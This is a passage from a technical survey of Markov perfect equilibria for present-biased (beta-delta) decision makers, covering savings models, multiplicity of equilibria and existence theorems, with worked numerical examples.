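3. Set V_t(s) = r(s,π_t(s)) + δ Σ P(s'|s,π_t(s)) V_{t+1}(s').

Each self uses β when choosing its action, but earlier selves value the result using δ alone. This procedure produces a deterministic Markov perfect equilibrium. Alj and Haurie also proved the finite-horizon result this way.

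The equilibrium is unique if no self is ever indifferent, but ties can produce many equilibria. In the toy process with 6 on offer in W, the self in W is indifferent between taking the 6 and waiting, so every probability q of waiting, from 0 to 1, is part of some equilibrium. The self in B can take 4.5 at once or move to W, which is worth 2.4 + 2.4q to it. It therefore moves if q is above 0.875 and takes the 4.5 if q is below 0.875.

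The equilibrium rule may change with the date even if the process does not. The table shows this for the worn machine, where making do earns 0.8, as before.

| Dates left after this one | Repairing is worth | Making do is worth | Choice | Choice if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | make do | make do |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.12 | repair | repair |
| 2 | 1.86 | 2.08 | make do | repair |
| 3 | 2.62 | 2.14 | repair | repair |
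| 4 | 2.68 | 2.90 | make do | repair |

The exponential discounter skips the repair only at the very end, when it is no longer worthwhile, whereas the present-biased agent alternates between repairing and skipping all the way back to date 0. In the growth model, the saving shares converged as the horizon lengthened. Here the choice at date 0 does not converge, because it depends on whether the number of remaining dates is odd or even.

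Lengthening the horizon two dates at a time gives a rule for the infinite horizon, such as "repair on odd dates and make do on even ones", which is also an equilibrium. On an even date, a self in D gets 4.36 from making do and 4.13 from repairing, because a machine repaired on an even date is worn again by the next even date, when the rule is to make do. On an odd date, it gets 4.44 from repairing and 3.96 from making do. The infinite-horizon problem therefore has at least three equilibria: always repairing and the two alternating rules. Backward induction never reaches always repairing, even though the selves that make do would all prefer it, since they would get 4.44 from repairing if every self repaired.

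### Exponential discounting as a special case

With β = 1, the equilibria are exactly the optimal policies. In that case Q^π(s,a) is the full exponential payoff from taking a and then following π, so V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions that π uses. In an equilibrium all of these attain the maximum, and so

V^π(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + δ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s') ].

This is the Bellman equation, whose only solution is V⋆, so V^π = V⋆ and π is optimal. Conversely, if a stationary policy π is optimal, then V^π = V⋆, which satisfies the Bellman equation. In each state s, the average of Q^π(s,a) over actions drawn from π then equals its maximum over all actions, so π puts no weight on worse actions and is an equilibrium.

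When β is below 1, V^π(s) exceeds the average of Q^π(s,a) by (1 − β)δ times the expected continuation value of the next state. The Bellman equation therefore becomes two conditions, that the policy maximises Q^π and that V^π is the value of that policy. Two equilibria can then have different values, as they do in the machine example, whereas all optimal policies of an exponential discounter have the same value.

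### What the restrictions exclude

A Markov rule cannot include threats or rewards for past behaviour. In the growth model, "save 28% as long as every earlier self has done so, and 17.6% otherwise" is not a Markov rule, because two selves with the same capital would act differently depending on how they came by it. A stationary rule cannot depend on the calendar either. This rules out the alternating plans for the machine, since its rewards are the same at odd and even dates. If the process had seasons, with repairs cheaper in winter, for example, the season would be part of the state and a stationary rule could respond to it.

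The name "Markov perfect equilibrium" comes from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who were studying competition between firms, not people with changing tastes. The term already appears in their *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (1987), but *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (1988) sets out the concept and the case for it. In their model, two firms take turns choosing a price or a quantity, and each choice lasts two periods. When a firm moves, the only part of the past that affects current or future profits is its rival's latest choice. Maskin and Tirole called this the "payoff-relevant" history and required each firm's strategy to depend on nothing else. Strategies don't depend on the date either, since the future looks the same from every period.

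One reason they gave was simplicity. Another was that such strategies fit how economists usually talk about firms reacting to each other. In their model, a firm cuts its price to win back customers, rather than to carry out a threat as in the standard theory of repeated games. They also pointed out that the repeated-game approach allows many equilibria.

Maskin and Tirole's own approach can also allow several equilibria. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* gives an example with seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of a sixth, in which two quite different equilibria exist if the firms are patient enough. In one, both firms keep the monopoly price of a half, because a firm that cut its price would set off a price war. In the other, they undercut each other until the price reaches zero, then wait for one of them to raise it again. Both equilibria involve randomised moves. The first also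 shows that fear of a rival's response can restrain a player under Markov strategies, as long as the action that provokes the response is still part of the state when the rival moves.

### The later defence

In those models the state was obvious. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, defined the state for games where it isn't. They group histories so that, if the other players ignore the differences within a group, each player has the same options and the same preferences after every history in it. The states are the groups in the coarsest such grouping. Preferences count as the same if one payoff function is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant.

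Maskin and Tirole's definition of a Markov strategy can be stricter than letting a rule depend on whatever variable the modeller calls the state. In the growth model with log utility, describe a self's action as the share of output it saves. More capital then adds the same amount to the payoff from every possible plan, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. All levels of capital therefore fall into one group, and a stationary Markov strategy must save the same share at each of them, as does the rule that Phelps and Pollak's successors found by guessing a constant share.

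Maskin and Tirole gave practical reasons for restricting attention to Markov strategies. The restriction often reduces the number of equilibria, which makes predictions more precise, and it leaves economists with fewer parameters to estimate. They also gave reasons of principle. Markov strategies are the simplest consistent with rationality, since no player responds to something merely because the others do. Players let bygones be bygones, so they behave alike in situations that are strategically alike. Markov strategies also fit the principle that minor causes should have minor effects.

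The principle that bygones are bygones counts against the machine's alternating rules, because a self faces the same rewards and options at odd and even dates. Those rules are not irrational, since a self that expects its successors to alternate does best by alternating too. Under the principle, though, selves should not expect each other to alternate.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein had objected that stationary strategies are not as simple as they look. Suppose a bargainer's strategy is always to demand 50% of the surplus, but the bargainer has demanded 60% in each of the first 17 rounds. The other side, which takes the strategy as given, still expects a demand of 50% in the next round. So the assumption simplifies behaviour but also stops beliefs from responding to past play. Likewise, if 17 selves in a row have made do when the equilibrium is to repair, the next one still expects its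 successors to repair. Maskin and Tirole sympathised, but replied that Rubinstein's example is really about players who are unsure of each other's preferences, which calls for a different model where players revise their beliefs as they watch each other act. The single-agent version would be an agent that is unsure of its own β and learns about it from its past choices.

Another objection is that almost everything in the past has some effect on payoffs, however small. If a repair done long ago still changed the machine's earnings slightly, the date of that repair would be payoff-relevant, and a Markov rule could depend on it as heavily as a non-Markov rule could. Maskin and Tirole answered by considering only equilibria close to those of the game in which the tiny effect is zero. They proved that such equilibria exist for almost all games with finitely many actions. After a small change in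 payoffs, these games still have an equilibrium near the original one, in which the players respond only slightly to the new information.

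## 1997 to 2018: savings models with many equilibria, or discontinuous ones

Maskin and Tirole hoped that restricting players to Markov strategies would leave few equilibria and so give sharper predictions. Economists learned how far this holds for a present-biased agent when they returned to the β-δ weights in models of household saving.

Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), took the weights that Phelps and Pollak had given to generations and applied them to the successive selves of one consumer. Most economists had avoided such preferences, although households seem to behave as if they want to limit their own future choices. At the end of 1994, more than two thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets consisted of pensions, houses, land and other things that are hard to spend quickly. Laibson compared these assets to the goose that laid the golden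 eggs, because they pay well over time but an owner who tries to get the value out at once loses much of it.

### Locking money away

Laibson's consumer has two accounts with the same rate of return. Money in the liquid account is available immediately, while money in the illiquid account arrives one period after the consumer asks for it. Each period, the current self collects its wage and liquid savings, chooses how much of this cash to consume, and divides the rest between the two accounts for the next self. Neither balance can be negative.

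Suppose the consumer has 1 to spend over three dates, with no wage, no interest and log utility, and let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. The first self would like to consume 0.54 now and have its successors consume 0.24 and 0.22. If all the money is liquid, the second self inherits 0.46 and consumes 0.32 of it. With the illiquid account, the first self puts 0.24 in the liquid account and 0.22 in the illiquid one. The second self would still like to consume 0.32 but can spend only 0.24, so the first self's plan is carried out.

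A wage makes this harder, because it arrives as cash and the previous self cannot lock it away. Laibson proved that, with a finite number of dates, the game between the selves has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium if the wage doesn't vary too much. Specifically, no self, if it consumed only its wage, may want to save part of it for a later date. With log utility and an interest rate that just offsets δ, this holds if the highest wage is at most 1/β times the lowest, or 1.5 times if β is two thirds.

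In this equilibrium, each self consumes all its cash, and the previous self decides how much cash it has. A self leaves the liquid account empty if it expects its successor to consume too much, and makes everything liquid if it expects its successor to consume too little. β does not enter this decision because the self is comparing two future dates.

The model explains why consumption follows income even among people with savings. In Laibson's example, the wage alternates between high and low years, and the consumer starts with illiquid savings of about three times a high year's wage. A 1% change in the wage still goes with a change in consumption of about 0.4%, although the consumer can foresee every change. Laibson also suggested that easier credit had contributed to the fall in American saving in the 1980s, because someone who can borrow at once against a house or pension has lost the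 lock. (The share of families with a third-party credit card, such as a Visa card, rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989.)

The limit on wages also rules out jumps in the third-last self's behaviour as its wealth changes. Such a jump would make the payoff of the self before it jump too, and comparing small changes in consumption would no longer identify that self's best choice. For the infinite horizon, Laibson considered only the equilibrium that the finite-horizon equilibria approach as the horizon lengthens. He had good reasons for both restrictions, but together they excluded most of the problems described below.

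### An Euler equation with a changing discount factor

Harris and Laibson (2001), in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, studied a consumer with a random income who cannot borrow. They derived a version of the Euler equation, the condition under which a consumer gains nothing by shifting a little consumption between one period and the next. For an exponential discounter who earns a gross return R on savings, it is

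u'(c) = δR E[u'(c')],

where u' is marginal utility, c is consumption now and c' is consumption next period.

To find the present-biased version, let x be the cash a self has and C(x) the amount it consumes, where every self follows the same rule C. If a self consumes c, the next self has x' = R(x − c) + y', where y' is the next self's income. The continuation value is V(x) = u(C(x)) + δE[V(x')], and the current self's equilibrium payoff is W(x) = u(C(x)) + βδE[V(x')]. The slope of C, written m(x), is the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra unit of cash that the self spends at once.

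Unless the ban on borrowing stops it, a self saves up to the point where

u'(c) = βδR E[V'(x')].

The slope V' is the unknown here. Subtracting β times V from W cancels everything after the present:

W(x) − βV(x) = (1 − β)u(C(x)).

An extra unit of cash is worth the same to a self whether it consumes the unit or saves it, since it has already balanced the two. So W'(x) = u'(c), and taking slopes on both sides gives

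βV'(x) = u'(c)[1 − (1 − β)m(x)].

Applying this to the next self and substituting it into the saving condition gives the result:

u'(c) = R E[(βδm' + δ(1 − m'))u'(c')],

where m' is the next self's marginal propensity to consume. The discount factor is now an average of βδ and δ, and m' sets the weights.

The current self cares about m', the part of an extra unit that the next self will consume, because it cannot control what happens to the money it leaves. It discounts that consumption by βδ, like anything else one period ahead. The next self will save the rest, and it values a unit saved as much as a unit consumed after applying β to everything beyond its own date. The current self doesn't apply β between those later dates, so it values the unit saved 1/β times as much as the unit consumed. This 1/β cancels the β in βδ, so the current self discounts the saved part by only δ.

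With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a self discounts by a factor of 0.45 if its successor will spend all of an extra unit of wealth, and by 0.88 if its successor will spend only 5% of it. A household that lives from one wage to the next therefore looks much more impatient than a rich household with the same β and δ. In the Phelps-Pollak model with log utility, each generation consumes 18% of output, and the same calculation gives 0.45 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.82, which is the equivalent exponential discount factor in that model.

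Harris and Laibson showed that a unique equilibrium exists, with consumption changing continuously with wealth, if income has a continuous probability density, the consumer can't borrow and β is close enough to 1. Ekeland and Lazrak point out that the proof appears to need random income. Later authors proved existence for much wider classes of random processes. Harris and Laibson later wrote in *Instantaneous Gratification* that badly behaved solutions appear only in a limited range of cases, mainly when people are much less averse to risk than log utility implies.

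### Expectations that fulfil themselves

A deterministic model with no last date may have several equilibria simply because each self acts on what it expects later selves to do. For example, suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 owns a goose, as in Laibson's metaphor. Keeping it earns 5 per period, and selling it earns 10 and ends the process.

If all later selves keep the goose, its continuation value is 25. The current self gets 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 15 from keeping the goose and 10 from selling it, so it keeps the goose. If all later selves would sell, the continuation value is 10. Keeping the goose is then worth 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9, so the current self sells. Both policies are stationary Markov perfect equilibria. In a third equilibrium, every self keeps the goose with probability one half. The continuation value is then 12.5, and both actions are worth 10.

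An exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 would keep the goose, and every present-biased self would also prefer the equilibrium in which they all keep it. But the agent may be unable to reach that equilibrium by trusting its successors, because in the selling equilibrium they would in fact sell. A known last date rules out keeping altogether, because the last self sells, since 10 is more than 5, so the one before it sells too, and so on back to the present.

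Nicolas Vieille and Jörgen Weibull showed in *Multiple Solutions under Quasi-Exponential Discounting* (2009) that a decision problem with β-δ weights can have more than one solution. The goose example has only two states and two actions, so multiplicity requires neither a continuous range of wealth nor a jump in behaviour.

### How a step holds itself up

Savings models can have infinitely many equilibria. In *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (2002, published in *Econometrica* in 2003), Krusell and Smith considered a consumer who faces no uncertainty and divides output between consumption and next period's capital. The growth model with log utility is a special case. It has the smooth equilibrium in which every self saves the same share of output, but Krusell and Smith also found a continuum of others. In these, the amount saved is an increasing step function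 of capital, and the steps get shorter as they approach a resting point, where capital stops changing.

In the growth model with θ = 1/3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, capital settles at 0.074 in the smooth equilibrium. It can settle at 0.1 instead if saving follows a step function whose steps start at about 0.0990, 0.0993, 0.0995, 0.0997 and so on, each step about two thirds as long as the one before. Each self then leaves exactly the amount of capital at which the next step starts. For example, a self that inherits at least 0.0990 but less than 0.0993 leaves 0.0993.

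If a self with capital of 0.0990 left slightly more than 0.0993, its successor would still be on the same step, so the successor would still leave 0.0995 and would consume all the extra output. Near 0.1, an extra unit of capital yields 1.55 units of output, which the current self values at 0.45 × 1.55 = 0.70, less than the unit it gave up. In the Euler equation, the next self's marginal propensity to consume is 1 on the flat part of a step.

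If it left slightly less than 0.0993, it would gain almost nothing today, but its successor would fall to the step below and leave 0.0993 instead of 0.0995. Every later self would then be one step behind. Krusell and Smith place the steps so that a self exactly at the edge of a step is indifferent between moving up a step and staying put. The current self still prefers that its successor move up because, as the previous section showed, when a self is indifferent, the option with the smaller immediate reward has the higher continuation value, by (1/β − 1) times the difference in rewards. The current self therefore leaves exactly enough to keep its successor on the higher step.

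This requires present bias. With β = 1, consecutive selves agree, so the difference in continuation value is zero and the current self has no reason to stay at the edge.

The resting point can be anywhere that the marginal product of capital lies between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). With the numbers above, those limits are 1.22 and 2.22, which correspond to long-run capital between 0.058 and 0.142 and long-run saving between 15% and 27% of output. Strotz's formula gave 15%, and 27% is the saving share in the market economy of Krusell and colleagues. For each resting point there is also a continuum of ways to place the steps. As β approaches 1, both limits approach 1/δ, the marginal product at which an exponential discounter's capital would settle.

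Step rules can be better or worse for the selves than the smooth rule, since some have resting points above 0.074 and others below it. The theorem establishes step rules only on an interval of capital around the resting point, which the selves in the game cannot leave. In the example, the interval extends up to 0.24, and a self with any amount of capital between 0.1 and 0.24 immediately leaves 0.1 to the next self. Below the resting point, the theorem guarantees only that the interval extends some distance.

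The model has a definite solution when the consumer has a finite horizon. In an early draft from 2000, Krusell and Smith could not rule out that, with an infinite horizon, two identical people in the same situation would decide differently, so the model might not predict what a given consumer would do.

One might hope to get rid of the extra equilibria by ruling out jumps, on the grounds that no real household saves in steps. This doesn't work in general. Ekeland and Lazrak found a continuum of resting points in a continuous-time growth model in which every saving rule is smooth. Their planner is a government that cares about overlapping generations, and its discount function is a mixture of two exponentials instead of the β-δ weights. Successive governments have no way to coordinate their beliefs about which rule the others will follow. (Economists have proposed several ways to choose among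 such equilibria, and a later section takes them up.)

### When the rule has to jump

In Krusell and Smith's model, the saving rule can jump but need not. *Continuous Markov Equilibria with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2015) proves that, in a common setting, the saving rule must jump in any equilibrium where each self picks a single level of assets. The consumer in this setting has a constant income and a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, and can borrow or save at an interest rate that just offsets δ. A debt limit keeps the consumer's wealth, counting future income, above zero.

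For example, suppose income is 1, utility is logarithmic, β = 0.9, δ = 0.8, and the consumer can't borrow. A unit of assets for the next period costs 0.8 today. An exponential discounter would keep its assets constant. A present-biased self never adds to its assets, because it would rather leave any saving to the next self.

A self with assets of 0.111 or less spends them all. At 0.111 it consumes 1.111, so at the margin it values 0.8 consumed now at 0.8/1.111 = 0.72, the same as one more unit saved for a successor who consumes 1. A self with somewhat more than 0.111 leaves something to its successor, who spends everything.

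No self leaves exactly 0.111. If a self left slightly less, its successor would spend all of each extra unit, and the discount factor in the Euler equation would be βδ = 0.72. If it left slightly more, its successor would spend only 0.58 of each extra unit and save the rest, so the factor would be 0.75. The incentive to save therefore rises as the amount left passes 0.111, and any self that finds it worthwhile to leave 0.111 will leave more. Poor selves leave less than 0.111 and rich ones leave more, so the saving rule skips that amount and can't be continuous.

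In the example, the jump comes at assets of about 0.288. A self with slightly less than this leaves only 0.093, which the next self spends. A self with 0.288 can do the same, consuming 1.21 now, 1.09 next period and 1 from then on. It can also keep its 0.288 and consume 1.06 forever, if its successors do likewise. It values the two options equally, so keeping the assets is part of an equilibrium. If it spent a little of them, its successor would run down about two thirds of the rest.

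Once 0.288 is a resting point, it acts as a new floor for any richer self, and there may be another resting point above it, and so on. Chatterjee and Eyigungor used this to explain why economists who solved such models on a computer, using a finite grid of asset levels, kept finding rules with many jumps and many resting points. This happened even in cases with a known smooth solution, and even when they gave the program that solution as its starting guess. The smooth solution requires that wealth can get arbitrarily close to zero, but a grid always has a lowest point. The programs were therefore solving a slightly different model, which has no smooth equilibria.

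### Lotteries

At a jump, a self is indifferent between two quite different plans, so it has a reason to gamble. In the example, the self with 0.288 can consume 1.06 and leave 0.288, or consume 1.21 and leave 0.093. Suppose a lender offers a contract that leaves the next self with either amount with equal probability, at a price equal to the average cost. The current self then consumes 1.14 for certain. Its expected continuation value is the average of the values under the two plans, but the utility of 1.14 is higher than the average of the utilities of 1.06 and 1.21. The gain is worth about 0.25% of today's consumption.

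Tossing a coin between the two plans would gain the self nothing, because today's consumption would also depend on the toss. The lottery puts all the risk on the next self's assets.

Chatterjee and Eyigungor let every self choose any fair lottery over next period's assets. In effect, this replaces the dips in the continuation value with straight lines, making it concave in the average amount left. They proved that an equilibrium then exists if assets have an upper limit as well as a lower one. Consumption and the average amount saved both rise continuously with wealth. In their stationary model with lotteries, the consumer always ends up at the debt limit, the only level at which assets stay constant.

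Random income can also reduce the number of jumps, since it smooths the continuation value. In calculations with log utility, β = 0.98 and an average income of 1, Chatterjee and Eyigungor found fewer jumps when the standard deviation of income was 0.01, and none when it was 0.02. The jumps returned when they lowered β to 0.96 and kept the standard deviation at 0.02. So when income varies this little, Harris and Laibson's condition that β be "close enough" to 1 may be quite demanding, and log utility does not prevent jumps.

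Including lotteries also affects the model's policy implications. Chatterjee and Eyigungor asked which debt limit would be best for a consumer who starts with no assets, this time with β = 0.9. With lotteries, a moderate limit is best because it lets the current self indulge once, while a looser one would let later selves run up too much debt. Without lotteries, welfare repeatedly falls and rises as the limit loosens, because the resting points move around. When income has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two versions give practically the same answer.

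### Saving or running down wealth

Some predictions hold in every equilibrium, however. Cao and Werning (2018), in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gave conditions under which the agent either saves at every level of wealth in all Markov equilibria or runs down its wealth at every level in all of them. Which one happens depends on whether the interest rate is above or below a threshold determined only by the agent's impatience.

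The Euler equation indicates where such a threshold should lie. Suppose the agent consumes a fixed share of its wealth and its wealth stays constant. It must then be consuming just the interest, so the share is m = (R − 1)/R. Consumption is constant too, so marginal utility cancels from the equation, leaving

1 = R[βδm + δ(1 − m)] = βδ(R − 1) + δ.

The interest rate R − 1 that keeps wealth constant is therefore (1 − δ)/(βδ). An exponential discounter with δ = 0.96 saves if the interest rate is above 4.2%. Present bias of β = 0.7 raises this threshold to 6.0%.

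This is also the lower limit of Krusell and Smith's range for the marginal product of capital. With a constant interest rate inside that range, they can make any level of wealth a resting point, but their selves choose only within an interval around that point. A self that could also save enough to leave the interval might prefer to, so their result need not conflict with Cao and Werning's.

In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's example with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, the interest rate of 25% is below the 27.8% threshold, so no self ever adds to its assets. A consumer who starts with assets of 0.288 may keep them forever, but one who starts with 0.28 has nothing left two periods later. β, δ and the interest rate therefore rule out saving here, but they don't determine how far a consumer's wealth will fall.

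## 2010 to 2022: existence theorems for large state spaces

Alj and Haurie's existence proof covers processes with finitely many states and actions, but in a savings model wealth can take any value in an interval. Replacing the interval with a fine grid makes the proof apply, but it can change the answer, as Chatterjee and Eyigungor found. Mathematicians and economists therefore looked for conditions under which an equilibrium exists on the interval itself.

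### Where the finite proof breaks down

A self with finitely many actions always has a best one. If it has a continuum of actions, a best one is sure to exist when its payoff is continuous in the action, and that continuity depends on the strategies of later selves.

Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022) survey the field in *Time Consistent Policies and Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* and show why a self may have no best choice when the horizon is longer. With three dates, the last self consumes everything, and the second has a single best choice that changes smoothly with its wealth. The first self's payoff is therefore continuous and has a maximum. But the payoff depends on how the second self responds to what it inherits, so it may not be concave and can have two equally high peaks. With four dates, the second self is in the position the first self was in with three, and it may switch from one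 peak to the other as its wealth rises. The first self's payoff can then jump, and it may have no maximum.

In such cases, the way a self breaks a tie can determine whether its predecessor has a best choice. In the previous section's example with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, a self with assets of 0.288 is indifferent between keeping them and running them down. Its predecessors prefer that it keep them, because the continuation value is 0.280 if it does and 0.265 if it runs them down. A slightly richer self leaves exactly 0.288, the smallest amount that its successor will keep. If its successor ran down 0.288 but kept anything above it, the richer self would have no best choice, since there is no smallest amount above 0.288.

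### What random shocks repair

Adding a little smooth randomness, as Bernheim and Ray did for finite horizons, helps here too. Suppose the next self's wealth is the amount saved plus a random income, uniformly distributed over a range of width 0.1. Saving 0.001 more then moves only 1% of the probability, from the bottom of the range to the top. The expected continuation value therefore changes by at most 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest continuation values, and each self now has a best choice.

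However, the shocks don't make the expected continuation value concave, so the best amount to save can still jump as wealth rises. An existence proof has to allow for such jumps.

Łukasz Balbus, Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak proved in 2020 that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists in an infinite-horizon savings model. They assumed that utility is increasing and strictly concave, that the distribution of next period's wealth changes gradually with saving, and that this distribution is atomless (no single level of wealth has positive probability) whenever a self saves anything. Harris and Laibson had also needed a smooth density and limits on risk aversion. The 2020 theorem allows unbounded utility, as long as it doesn't tend to grow faster than δ discounts it.

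The proof relies on the fact that saving never falls as wealth rises. If a self is indifferent between saving 2 and saving 3, a richer self strictly prefers 3, because it gives up less utility by saving the extra unit. Such ties occur at only countably many wealth levels, because each one takes up a separate gap in the range of saving levels, here the gap from 2 to 3, and a line can hold only countably many non-overlapping gaps.

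Any sequence of non-decreasing saving rules has a subsequence that converges at every level of wealth, except perhaps where the limiting rule jumps. It has only countably many jumps, which have zero probability under the shocks, so the expected continuation values converge too. A self's best reply therefore varies continuously with the rule that later selves follow, and a fixed-point theorem yields a deterministic rule that is a best reply to itself.

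Balbus, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also let utility and the shocks differ from date to date. In that case they worked backwards from ever more distant dates to obtain a nested family of sets of plans, and proved without a fixed-point theorem that at least one plan lies in all of them. That plan is an equilibrium, but its rule may change with the date.

### When saving buys a lower risk of ruin

*Time consistent Markov policies in dynamic economies with quasi-hyperbolic consumers* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2014) made a different assumption about the shocks. The next state is either drawn from one of a few fixed lotteries or is ruin, a state worth zero that the agent never leaves. The agent's action changes the probabilities of ruin and of each lottery, but not the lotteries themselves. This assumption is restrictive, and the distribution of the next state is not atomless because ruin has positive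 probability. But the model can have several goods and several actions, and the proof provides a method of computation.

The method starts with a guess at the continuation value. The current self chooses its best action given this guess, and the value of that choice, discounted by δ alone, becomes the new guess. Under exponential discounting, a higher guess always produces a higher new guess, but this can fail with present bias. If the guess rises more at low wealth than at high wealth, the current self has less reason to save, which may leave earlier selves worse off.

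Under the ruin assumption, a higher guess for the value function always leads to a higher new guess. Ruin is always worth zero and the only effect of saving now is to make it less likely, so raising the value of all other states gives the current self more reason to save, which its earlier selves wanted it to do anyway. Starting from zero, the guesses rise to the lowest equilibrium value, and starting from an upper bound, they fall to the highest one. If the two limits are equal, there is only one equilibrium.

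For example, let wealth lie between 0 and 1, and let utility be the square root of consumption. If a self saves y, the next self's wealth is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability √y. Otherwise, all later selves have nothing. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Starting from 0, successive guesses at the average continuation value after avoiding ruin are 0.67, then 0.75. Starting from 10, they are 6.0, then 3.6. Both sequences converge to 0.786, and each self consumes 89% of its wealth. With β = 1, it would consume 64%.

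Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2018), in *On uniqueness of time-consistent Markov policies for quasi-hyperbolic consumers under uncertainty*, added the assumptions that utility is strictly concave and that each extra unit saved reduces the risk of ruin by no more than the one before. By their theorem, the equilibrium is then unique, and successive guesses converge to it from any starting point. The error shrinks by a factor of δ in each round, as it does for the Bellman equation.

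The theorem is false as stated, because a version of Laibson's goose satisfies its assumptions and has two equilibria. Suppose the owner has 10, and each unit it saves, up to 5, adds 19 percentage points to the probability of having 10 again next period rather than being ruined. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, and let the utility of consuming c be c − 0.001c², which is strictly concave but almost linear. Giving up a unit of consumption then lowers current utility by between 0.98 and 1.

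- If later selves save nothing, having 10 has a continuation value of 9.9. Saving a unit is worth 0.4 × 0.19 × 9.9 = 0.75, so the current self saves nothing either.
- If later selves save 5, the continuation value is 20.7. Saving a unit is worth 1.58, so the current self also saves 5.

The paper has a further condition linking δ to β, but drops it when wealth is bounded, as it is here. The error in the proof comes from adding a constant to the continuation value of every state. If the constant is added to ruin too, the self's choice doesn't change, but the next step requires ruin to be worth zero. The 2014 results don't depend on this step. In the goose example, guesses lead to 9.9 when they start from zero and to 20.7 when they start from an upper bound.

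### Equations for an equilibrium assumed to exist

Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci's *A Theory of Markovian Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Discrete Time* (2014) extended the Bellman equation to a wide class of problems in which the agent's preferences change over time. The extended version is a system of equations that any equilibrium must satisfy. With β-δ weights, it amounts to the two conditions from earlier, that the policy maximises Q^π and that V^π is the value of that policy.

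The system is useful for finding explicit solutions, and Björk and Murgoci used it to solve a portfolio problem with log utility. But they did not prove that an equilibrium exists, and they described existence and uniqueness as "in fact quite complicated". Mei (2020), in *Time-inconsistent Risk-sensitive Equilibrium for Countable-stated Markov Decision Processes*, noted that most work on related continuous-time problems also gives only conditions for checking whether a candidate is an equilibrium. He proved existence for a problem with countably many states and a finite horizon, in which the agent is sensitive to risk and discounts future costs. This combination makes the agent's preferences inconsistent over time even if the discounting is exponential.

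### Densities instead of an order

The 2020 proof works because wealth levels can be put in order. States made up of several quantities, such as stocks of two goods, have no natural order. Nowak had avoided this difficulty in 2010 by assuming that transition probabilities have densities. In 2021, he and Jaśkiewicz weakened his assumptions and showed how much randomisation an equilibrium needs.

Their basic theorem requires rewards to be bounded and continuous in the action, and the set of available actions in each state to be compact (closed and bounded, if actions are numbers). Every transition distribution must have a density with respect to a single reference distribution p over states. A small change in the action must also move only a small amount of probability. The random income above meets this last requirement. A savings model without shocks does not, because any change in saving,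 however small, moves all the probability from one point to another.

Under these conditions, a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium exists, though it may be randomised. With finitely or countably many states, the transition probabilities need only vary continuously with the action, so the theorem includes Alj and Haurie's.

Each self has a best action, because its expected continuation value varies continuously with the action even if later selves behave erratically. It is harder to find a suitable sense in which policies converge. For example, a policy might divide the wealth scale into narrow stripes and consume everything on even-numbered stripes and half on odd-numbered ones. As the stripes get narrower, the action at a given level of wealth may keep switching, so the policy doesn't converge in the ordinary sense. Averaged over any interval of wealth, however, it approaches a policy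 that tosses a fair coin at every level of wealth to choose between the two actions.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak treated policies as close if they have similar averages in this sense. Every sequence of randomised policies then has a convergent subsequence. Because transitions have densities with respect to p, a self's expected continuation value depends only on averages over many states, so this value converges too. These two properties let them apply a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional sets, which gives a policy that is a best reply to itself, except perhaps in a set of states with zero probability under p. No action leads to this set with positive probability, so the selves there can switch to best actions without affecting other selves.

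The method does not produce a deterministic equilibrium, because a sequence of deterministic policies can converge to a randomised one, as the stripes do.

Nowak's 2010 theorem also required that the highest density any action gives each possible next state have a finite integral over those states. The 2021 paper gives an example that satisfies the new conditions but not this one. In it, a small action a puts probability a on a very narrow interval just below a, where the density is 2/a. The highest density near a point z is then 2/z, so its integral down to zero is infinite.

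### Two actions are enough

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also proved that, under the same conditions, there is an equilibrium that uses at most two actions in each state. To see why, suppose an equilibrium uses three actions in some state, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Earlier selves, who discount by δ alone from that date on, value these actions at 10, 12 and 20, for an average of 13. Choosing the action worth 10 with probability 0.7 and the action worth 20 with probability 0.3 also gives 13. The self in that state accepts the change because it is indifferent among the actions it uses in equilibrium. Other selves are unaffected because the continuation value is the same.

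Sometimes one action is enough. If the equilibrium randomises over a whole interval of consumption levels, for example, then by continuity at least one of those levels is worth exactly the average. The self can simply choose that level in every such state. But one has to know the equilibrium to check this, and in general the number of actions cannot be reduced to one. (The two-state process published in 2021 is a counterexample.)

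### Letting the state toss the coin

A deterministic equilibrium exists if the state contains enough independent noise to replace the randomising. Suppose an equilibrium takes each of two actions with probability one half, and the state includes a number y, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 each period. The current self can take one action if y is below 0.5 and the other if it is above. This rule is deterministic, and it leaves earlier selves' expected continuation value unchanged because they don't know y in advance.

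If y also affects rewards, dividing its range in half may change the average value, so the division has to be chosen more carefully. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak used a theorem by Evgenii Dynkin and Igor Evstigneev to show that a suitable division exists. In their example, the controller of a production process influences the capital stock but not the accompanying technological shocks.

The formal condition is that p is atomless and that dividing up the states using only the transition densities and the sets of available actions, however finely, always leaves some variation in the state within each part. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak took this idea from *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2013), which uses a similar condition to prove that equilibria exist in games between several players but does not show that those equilibria can be deterministic.

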